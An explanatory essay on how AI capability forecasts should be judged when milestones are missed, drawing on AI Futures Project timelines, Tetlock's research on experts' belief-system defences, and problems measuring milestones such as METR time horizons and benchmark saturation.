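# When AI forecasts miss: how forecasters explain it, and when a missed milestone refutes the model behind it

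## What a missed forecast can mean

AI forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as write all of a company's software or run its research. A milestone is a capability or event of this sort, defined precisely enough to forecast when it will arrive. Forecasters have been making and revising such predictions for decades. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. When a date passes and the milestone has not arrived, it is harder than it looks to say what that means.

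The AI Futures Project is a research group that publishes AI forecasts and the models behind them. On 10 November 2026, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They conclude from the forecast that the industry urgently needs to pause or slow down.

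If no company has such a system by the start of 2028, that may or may not refute the group's account of how AI progresses. It depends on how the forecasters arrived at 2027, how much probability they put on it, and whether anyone slowed AI development in the meantime.

### Forecast, model and scenario

A forecast gives the probability that a milestone will be reached by a certain date. The model behind it is the set of claims about causes and rates of progress from which the forecaster derives that date. People often confuse the two, but one can be wrong while the other is right.

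The AI Futures Project's main model, for example, starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The model extends the trend in those measurements until it reaches an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It adjusts for changes in the supply of computing power and staff, and for the help that AI gives to its own development. A second stage covers the step from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, which depends largely on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Some of the model's numbers come from data, and the group says openly that the rest are guesses.

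The group's members then adjust the model's output. In December 2025 the model, run with Eli Lifland's chosen inputs, gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032. He added the time mainly for "unknown model limitations and mistakes", and partly for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. His forecast therefore already allowed for the model being wrong, and an Automated Coder arriving in 2032 would fit his forecast better than the model's.

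The November forecast depends even less on a single model, because Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, they got even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. If 2027 passes without the milestone, that would count against the first method much more than the second, and it is what the third method implies.

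A scenario, by contrast, describes one possible course of events in detail so that readers can picture it and argue with it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrated the rise of a fictional company called OpenBrain, wrote two endings, and described the result as "one of many possible futures". In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that most of the futures the team considered plausible would go slower.

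Any long scenario will get details wrong, since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. It is more useful to measure how fast the real world is moving along the predicted path. A pace multiplier does this by dividing the speed of real progress by the speed the scenario predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the multiplier for *AI 2027* at about 0.7 to 0.9. A scenario can run late by this measure even if the model behind it has most of the causes right.

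### Probabilities over dates

Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates instead of naming one. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026, for some milestone.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| Later, or never | 30% | |

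The mode is the most likely date, here 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival, here 2029, because the running total of probability passes 50% during that year. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone can arrive decades later than expected but only a little earlier, so the median comes after the mode. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also give a 70% chance that 2027 will pass without the milestone.

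The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, and their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared that old mode with newer medians. Part of the difference between those figures comes from the switch in statistic rather than from a change in the authors' views.

Real distributions can be far more lopsided than the invented one. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070. His co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030 for the same three probabilities. If there were still no Automated Coder in the middle of 2030, that would be an outcome to which Kokotajlo had given less than a 10% chance and Lifland close to 50%. The same miss can therefore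 be a serious problem for one forecaster but not for another, even when they work from the same model.

Whether a forecast missed also depends on whether it came with a condition. An unconditional forecast gives the overall chance that the milestone arrives, while a conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 if nobody slows AI development, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The same forecaster can therefore consistently call arrival in 2027 likely if there is no slowdown, but less likely than not overall.

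The November forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If a substantial slowdown happens in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecast would remain untested, though people may well disagree about what counts as substantial.

### Five explanations of a miss

If the condition seems to have held but the milestone was still missed, the outcome may be one that the forecast treated as unlikely but possible. Otherwise, the model may have a wrong parameter or the wrong structure, an auxiliary assumption may have failed, or someone may have measured the milestone badly. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but each requires the forecaster to change something different.

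A missed forecast requires the least revision when the model treated the miss as unlikely but possible. "Likely" means a chance above one half, so a forecaster who calls 2027 likely may still be giving a 30% or 40% chance that it passes without the milestone, and events with those odds happen often. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that, if nobody did anything to slow down, the lack of anything close to one by the end of 2028 would be "surprising to me but not shocking". A forecaster in this position can keep the model, remove the year that has passed, and scale up the remaining probabilities. In the table above, 70 points of probability remain once 2027 is over, and dividing each remaining entry by 0.7 moves the median from spring 2029 to the middle of 2030. The forecaster's beliefs about what drives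 AI progress haven't changed, so a later median doesn't by itself mean that the forecaster now thinks the model was wrong.

A forecaster who blames a parameter for a miss keeps the model's equations and changes a number fed into them. The August update by Lifland and colleagues contains a model simple enough to check by hand, based on "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2x in August, that the part above 1x doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time were three and a half months, which is what he gets from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, the date would be November 2027. If the doubling time stayed at five months but uplift in August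 had been only 1.04x, which he treats as roughly the lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A modeller could therefore fit almost any arrival date after the fact by adjusting that parameter, and it would be hard to learn much from the fit.

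Wrong structure is a more fundamental problem because the model's equations leave out a cause or connect the causes wrongly. The forecaster has to rebuild the model, which may change much more than the missed date. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. The group says these modelling changes moved its views more than the new evidence did.

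Kwa's own model has a very different structure from the AI Futures Project's. It has 8 parameters rather than 33, doesn't use time horizons, doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and assumes that AI approaches full automation of research and development without reaching it. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. However, whether a difference is one of parameters or structure depends partly on how the modeler chose to write the model. For example, faster-than-exponential growth in capability is a setting in the AI Futures Project's model, but the structure of Kwa's model rules it out unless the inputs themselves grow that fast.

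An auxiliary assumption is anything outside the core of the model that the forecast depends on, such as steady investment or no government restriction. Kwa assumes that until 2029 the research workforce doubles every year and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. If a financial crash halted data-centre construction in 2027, his dates would be too early even though his equations might still describe AI progress correctly. The forecaster would then have to correct the assumption. He could also check this explanation by running the old model with the investment that actually occurred and seeing whether it gives a later date that fits.

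What lies outside the core is not always obvious. In METR's note, Kwa concludes that every sensible model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody slows it on purpose. A government ban is clearly outside the core. But Kwa's description of a wall includes AI companies failing to find new ways to improve their systems, and a model of AI progress is largely about whether they will keep finding them. If they didn't, it would seem odd to say that the model was right and only an assumption was wrong.

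The remaining possibility is that the milestone was measured badly. The forecaster then disputes the miss itself and can keep the model and the date, but has to correct the test or the record of what happened. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is open to this kind of dispute because it depends on whether a company would rather rely entirely on AI or employ the best people without any AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders have to judge from indirect signs, which are hard to calibrate. As of August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were unsure what time horizon would correspond even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

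Outsiders may also be looking at the wrong systems. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues that released models alone can support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He says that view no longer holds once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A company could in principle reach a milestone some time before anyone outside could confirm it.

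Telling these explanations apart is difficult even for the people who built the model, as the November update shows with a case where progress came faster than forecast. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. An unlikely event could simply have happened. METR's estimate could also be off, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and AI was only one cause of that total. The group mostly examined the model, considering different parameters and different structures, and reached no strong conclusion about which was at fault.

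With so many explanations available, a forecaster can always find one that leaves the favoured theory alone. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, uses the term "belief-system defence" for an argument that protects a forecaster's theory after a failed prediction. Such an argument may still be sound, because sometimes the crash or the ban really did happen. Whatever the forecaster says about it, a miss can favour one model over another. The usual measure of this is the Bayes factor, which is how much more probable an observation is under one model than under a rival. If one model gave a 40% chance that 2027 would pass without the milestone and a rival gave 95%, a miss favours the rival by a factor of 95 divided by 40, or about 2.4.

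## How experts defend their theories after failed predictions

Tetlock began studying failed predictions after watching American political advisers explain away their own in the 1980s. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, while conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Few on either side foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or the Soviet collapse, yet both sides explained their mistakes without changing their views. To find out whether experts generally react this way, Tetlock needed forecasts they had committed to beforehand.

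### Who the experts were and what they predicted

Tetlock's main study, reported in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), ran for almost 20 years. Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It* gives the totals as 284 experts and over 82,000 predictions. Other accounts give about 28,000 predictions, perhaps because they count questions, and each question asked for three probabilities. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. A question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or which of three ranges GDP growth would fall into. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

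As a group, the experts were barely more accurate than someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance, though they did much better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. Their accuracy did not depend on years of experience or on whether they were forecasting in their own specialty, but it did depend on how they thought. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types taken from an essay by Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who piece together many smaller ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes made more accurate forecasts than hedgehogs. The economist John Kay gives some of the questionnaire items. Hedgehogs tended to agree that people too often abandon good ideas too quickly, and foxes tended to agree that they could usually see how both sides of a conflict might be right.

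In two earlier papers, from 1998 and 1999, Tetlock used a closely related measure called need for closure. People with a high need for closure settle quickly on a simple explanation and stick to it, even when evidence contradicts it.

### How far they changed their minds

To measure how experts reacted to being wrong, Tetlock needed to know how much they should have changed their minds. He asked them in advance how confident they were in their own understanding of the situation, how likely an outcome was if that understanding was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem then gives how much their confidence should change once the outcome is known. Tetlock called these advance commitments "reputational bets".

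Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives some event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%, a drop of 23 points. If it doesn't happen, confidence should rise to about 89%, a gain of 9 points.

Real experts moved less than this. Each figure below is the share of the required shift that the experts made, as reported in LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*.

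| | After a wrong forecast | After a right forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

In the invented example, the average hedgehog would lose only about 4 points of confidence after a miss, and the average fox about 13. Some of the real hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

The gap between the two columns may matter more than the low numbers. Foxes changed their confidence too little, but by about the same share of the warranted amount whether they had been right or wrong. Hedgehogs raised their confidence by most of the warranted amount after a hit, but lowered it by little of the warranted amount after a miss. Suppose the rival theory in the example is true, so the event has a 60% chance. The fox would then lose about 6 points of confidence per forecast on average. The hedgehog's gains and losses would almost cancel, leaving confidence near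 80% even though the theory is false.

The 1998 paper has a simpler version of the same finding. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock asked experts to rate on a nine-point scale how sound their reading of the basic political forces had been. The average rating for each topic ranged from 6.5 to 7.6 among experts who had been right and from 6.3 to 7.1 among those who had been wrong.

### Seven ways to explain a miss

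Experts who had been wrong usually had an explanation for why their theory was still sound. Tetlock listed five of these belief-system defences in the 1999 paper and seven in the book.

Many forecasts have the form "if A happens, B will follow", so when B doesn't follow, the expert can say that A never properly happened. Some of Tetlock's experts argued that real shock therapy, meaning an abrupt move to a market economy, would have prevented hyperinflation, but that nobody had carried it out. This can be a perfectly good answer, but it is much more convincing if the expert said beforehand what would count as real shock therapy.

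Other experts accepted that the condition for their prediction had been met but blamed an outside shock for the failure. They argued, for instance, that rapid privatisation would have produced the predicted growth if the government hadn't also run an imprudent monetary policy. They still held that privatisation leads to growth, but now counted imprudent monetary policy among the things that can prevent it.

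Another defence is that the predicted outcome almost happened. In 1988 some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Afterwards they tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded and would have proved them right. Experts who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Both claims are reasonable, but nobody can test them. Tetlock tried giving experts partial credit for near misses. LeCompte reports that this helped hedgehogs, who had more misses, but that they matched foxes only when the credits were implausibly large.

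An expert can also say that only the timing was wrong. Some experts said that hardline communists might yet take over in Moscow and that the European Union might yet fall apart. This defence is especially relevant to AI. A well-known example comes from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1958 paper with his collaborator Allen Newell. The first, as quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". The exception for a ban was never needed, because computers were nowhere near good enough by 1968. A chess expert whose recollections appear on the Chessprogramming wiki laughed at the prediction at the time. The program behind it had never played a tournament game and had shown serious weaknesses against people.

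A computer did beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon later said he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. This is a fairly candid version of the timing defence, since he gave the size of his error. It also has some merit. As late as 1984, a panel of experts couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, and Simon was right that one would. But he and Newell had based their forecast partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", and they badly misjudged how far that speed would take them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, was a specialised chess machine, so its victory is little evidence for or against another of their four predictions, that most theories in psychology would soon take the form of computer programs.

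Saying that only the timing was wrong is an even weaker defence when the forecaster's main claim was about timing. An expert who thinks the European Union is unstable can be right about that even after getting the decade wrong. But a model of AI timelines consists mostly of claims about rates, so a forecaster who uses this defence admits an error in the model or in the assumptions fed into it.

Some experts argued that politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to count against anyone's theory. Collins notes that people who started the study thinking they were good at forecasting sounded sceptical of forecasting itself by the end. If politics is that unpredictable, though, they should have given less confident forecasts, and they can't take much credit for the ones that came true.

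Experts also claimed to have made the right mistake, arguing that it's better to be safe than sorry. Someone who raises a false alarm about a war might reasonably say that missing a real one would have been much worse. That could justify the warning, but it isn't evidence that war was likely. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for this defense too, and the hedgehogs still didn't catch up.

The last defence is bad luck, which is hard to dispute for a single forecast but easy to check over many, because events that an expert rates at 10% should happen about one time in ten.

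AI forecasters who blame a government slowdown for a miss are using the first defence if their forecast came with a condition, as the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 does, and the second if it didn't. They may well add that the milestone was close when the government stepped in, or that it will still arrive once the restrictions end. Forecasters who had called for a slowdown could also say that they had made the right mistake, or that their warning had worked. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this a self-negating prophecy. Their example is that an intelligence agency with information specific enough to act on would have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. Any of these claims about AI might be true, but a forecaster could use five of the seven defences in response to a single policy, which is a reason to want some evidence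 for each.

### What survives of *When Prophecy Fails*

Long before Tetlock's work, psychologists had a famous account of how people react to failed predictions. In 1954 Dorothy Martin predicted an apocalyptic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the group, and in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that its members responded to the failure by believing more strongly and starting to recruit. They took this as evidence of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. They argued that winning converts relieved this discomfort. The book is probably why so many people expect forecasters to become more committed to their views after a prediction fails.

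In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues that more or less the opposite happened, and that Martin recanted, her group dissolved, and its members stopped trying to win converts. Kelly worked from contemporary periodicals, one researcher's original notes and evidence about the members' later lives, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He also accuses the researchers of fabricating psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation, and writes that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events. If he is right, the researchers helped produce the behaviour they claimed to have observed.

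Other research had already cast doubt on the recruiting claim. Kelly found that later studies of groups whose predicted apocalypse did not happen generally failed to replicate the original result (quoted in Skeptophilia, a science blog). Hardyck and Braden made one of the first attempts in 1962, with a Pentecostal sect. Still, The Debrief's reporter says that not everybody thinks Kelly has overturned the decades-old research (quoted in SocraticGadfly, 2025).

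The 1954 case no longer looks like good evidence that people respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting. The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on laboratory experiments, which Kelly's archival work doesn't address. Other evidence suggests that groups can outlive a failed prophecy by reinterpreting it. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, the 1985 article *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* concluded that believers may not regard a prophecy's failure in the physical world as a spiritual failure. A forecaster does something similar by arguing that a milestone arrived in a form that outsiders couldn't see. Tetlock's results don't depend on Festinger's, because Tetlock compared experts with their own recorded probabilities.

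A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team did roughly what they said the cult had done: they made a bold prediction, saw it fail, misreported the result and then campaigned successfully for their theory.

### When a defence is evidence of bias

Any of these defences can be true, as Tetlock says, so using one doesn't show that an expert is biased. In his 1999 paper, he found that among experts who had been wrong, those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their original confidence, while those who didn't defend themselves tended to lower it. Biased experts would behave this way, but so would honest experts with good defences, since someone with good reason to think a shock caused the miss should keep the theory.

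The average shifts are harder to excuse. When an expert gives a 20% chance of a miss, that figure should already include the chance of shocks. After a miss, experts who find that a shock was to blame can fairly shift less than Bayes' theorem required beforehand, and those who look for a shock and don't find one should shift more. If the original probabilities were sensible, these cases should roughly balance, and the average shift should be near 100% of the required amount. Hedgehogs averaged 19%, and foxes averaged 59%, which is also well short. The hedgehogs may have had bad luck, since they were all forecasting the same period and one event like the Soviet collapse could upset many forecasts at once, but it would take a lot of bad luck to explain a gap as large as theirs.

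Better evidence comes from whether experts apply the same standard to their correct forecasts as to their failed ones. Luck and outside shocks can make a forecast come true as well as fail, so an expert who takes them seriously should sometimes say "I was right, but only by accident". The experts in the 1998 paper who had been right credited their sound reading of the situation. Some asymmetry is natural, because people look harder for an explanation when something has gone wrong. But if experts only ever find reasons to discount their misses, the effect on their beliefs is the same whatever the reason for the asymmetry.

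Experts also judged themselves more leniently than their rivals. They often said that a near miss shouldn't count against them. That defense, if valid, should apply to everyone, but according to Collins, almost nobody offered it on behalf of other people who had predicted something that didn't happen.

The 1998 paper describes another double standard, summed up in its subtitle, *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. Tetlock asked experts about theories such as neorealist balancing, which says that states will band together against any state that threatens to become too powerful, and which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. He then suggested ways history could have gone differently, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory tended to reject such suggestions,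 most often by saying that the change wouldn't have mattered in the long run. That alone could be reasonable, because they might have had good grounds for the theory. But the experts with the highest need for closure were both the most likely to dismiss close calls that threatened their theories and the most likely to use close calls to defend their own failed forecasts. In the book, similarly, hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, which included their own forecasts, as full of accidents.

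People may do all this without noticing. Tetlock and Mellers describe how partisans ask whether they can believe a claim they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. Faulty memory makes this worse. LeCompte reports that experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were, and other people's as less accurate.

### How far this applies to AI forecasters

None of these percentages comes from a study of AI forecasters, so it would be a mistake to assume that a particular AI forecaster moves 19% or 59% as far as they should. Tetlock's experts were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, and had little to lose by being wrong. By contrast, AI forecasters such as Lifland and Kokotajlo publish full probability distributions and the models behind them, which makes it much harder to misremember what they said. They also revise often, and in forecasting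 tournaments frequent small revisions have been a sign of skill.

On the other hand, they have public reputations to protect. Tetlock and Mellers note that having to answer for a judgement after making it can push people to justify it and can strengthen existing biases. Publishing forecasts may make people more honest about their misses, more defensive, or both.

There is also much less data on AI forecasters. Tetlock could average over thousands of questions, while an AI forecaster may have a handful of major milestones, most of them years away and many dependent on the same few trends. That is too few to judge with much confidence whether a forecaster makes excuses too often. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) analysed longer-range political forecasts, which experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons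 but not at predicting changes to national borders. These results don't settle how well expertise should work in forecasting AI progress, which might resemble either task or neither.

Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts for the chance that Canada would break up, and then asked them to split the possible futures into many branches. The probabilities of the branches should have added up to 1, but Collins reports that the sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes. Open-minded people seem to be good at imagining how each branch could happen, and so find too many of them likely. If people who forecast AI are similar, open-mindedness won't protect them from this error, and adding detail to their scenarios could make it worse.

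The test for uneven standards is the easiest to apply to AI forecasts, because it requires only a record of what a forecaster said. Tetlock and Karvetski propose that rival schools negotiate their reputational bets in advance, which would mean agreeing on how much each possible outcome should change their minds. Without such a bet, readers can still compare how a forecaster treats welcome and unwelcome surprises. For example, governments sometimes speed AI up by funding it or making data centres easier to build. A forecaster who blames a miss on government restrictions should be equally willing to say that government help brought a milestone forward, and to take less credit when the milestone arrives on time.

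## Deciding whether the milestone was missed

Tetlock's experts argued mostly about why their forecasts had failed, since it was usually clear that they had. Anyone could see, for example, whether the Soviet Union still existed. With AI, well-informed people can disagree about whether a milestone was reached even after the forecast date has passed. The disagreement is often honest, but it also gives forecasters a convenient defence, because if they deny that they missed, they don't have to explain why.

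### Whose code, and which code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Taken literally, the deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

If Amodei meant all the software in the world, he was almost certainly wrong on both dates. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2026 that over the previous year "many companies and teams" had basically reached the point where AI writes about 100% of their code. That is still well short of the whole industry. If Amodei meant only Anthropic, or the companies quickest to adopt AI, he may have been right, or wrong by some months. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they depend on each company's own count.

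Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that when the leaders of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it was safer to expect it in six to 18 months. This rule of thumb puts Amodei's 90% milestone between September 2025 and September 2026. That range fits Narayanan's account of the leading teams but not his account of software in general.

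Even one company's share of AI-written code depends on how it counts. It could include every line produced or only the lines that ended up in its products, and including every line would give AI a larger share if programmers use it for a lot of throwaway experiments. The company would also have to decide who gets the credit for a function that a programmer specified in detail, AI wrote and the programmer then corrected.

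A forecast can also come true without the consequences people expected. Narayanan recalls widespread hopes and fears that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. He says companies still need people and ship software only moderately faster. Someone who thought Amodei was predicting the end of programming might call his forecast a miss even at a company where AI writes every line. But Amodei's milestone was the share of code written by AI, so that person would be judging a different forecast.

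### Loose definitions and unreleased models

The same problem affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence on a much larger scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, scenarios and models based on computing power for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that may sound much alike. Framing a question differently, with the same definition, can move the answers by another 10 to 15 years.

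Sarma and colleagues don't think definitions explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. They recommend that governments set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI autonomously completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are better than "AGI", but people would still have to agree on how often the AI must succeed, and on whether "half" refers to tasks, hours or value.

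The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on what a company would prefer. An Automated Coder, for example, would have to be worth more to a company than all its software engineers. OpenAI has asked its researchers questions of roughly this kind. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports a survey on what researchers would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The first result suggests that an Automated Coder has nearly arrived and the second suggests that it is further off, so someone who wanted to declare the milestone reached would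 quote the first. Both questions are hypothetical, and neither is quite the one in the definition.

Because some models are unreleased, forecasters also have to specify whether a milestone is reached when an internal model qualifies, when the company announces it, or when an outsider confirms it. The choice can matter. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Companies also decide what outsiders may see, and Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in METR's study of the company. Forecasters can partly address this by setting a second deadline for public evidence to appear.

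### Tests that wear out

Forecasters can try to avoid these arguments by predicting a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, but benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Researchers then write a harder test, but as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, its scores aren't comparable with those on the old one. Ideally, a forecast for 2030 would use a test hard enough for that year's systems, but such a test probably doesn't exist yet.

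Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 8% of a test's questions. A system that answers everything correctly will score 92%, and a forecast of "95% by the end of 2027" will fail however good AI gets. If the test's makers later fix the key, the same answers will score 100% and the forecast will have come true. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a system that saw the questions during training can reach the target score without the ability the test was meant to measure.

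In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the measurements instead. He assembled public records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, covering model releases, results, corrections, contamination findings and changes of method. He wanted to relate the computing power used to train each system to what it could do, but only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies with closed models increasingly don't disclose compute, and none of the 35 openly downloadable models in his sample had a time horizon.

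Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. This is partly because he selected systems that had the data he needed, and he doesn't present the sample as a census. The concentration is still a reason for caution about one of the RAND findings. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because several independent methods show it, but surveys, markets and models are less independent to the extent that they all draw on METR's chart.

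### How METR computes a time horizon

METR designed the time horizon to avoid the problem of incomparable tests. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing how long skilled people take to do them. The best models had reached a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks that take those people that long. That figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

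The calculation starts with many attempts, about eight runs per task for each model according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with h = 4 hours and k = 1. It has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 33% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. It reaches 80% on tasks of one hour, so its 80% time horizon is only a quarter of its 50% time horizon. People who say that this model "can do four-hour tasks" are leaving out that it fails half of them.

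The curve's reliability depends on the tasks near the point where it crosses 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a post criticising how people use the results, points out that the best models of 2025 scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. METR had made the tasks' topics public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

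In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise, but it also changed the scale. Costa compared seven models scored under both versions. If one model's horizon was twice another's under the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long under the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would therefore double in a little under six on the new one, even with the same models. Seven models is a very small sample, and Costa's interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to nearly twice his estimate. A forecaster who named a time horizon in 2025 should still say which version counts.

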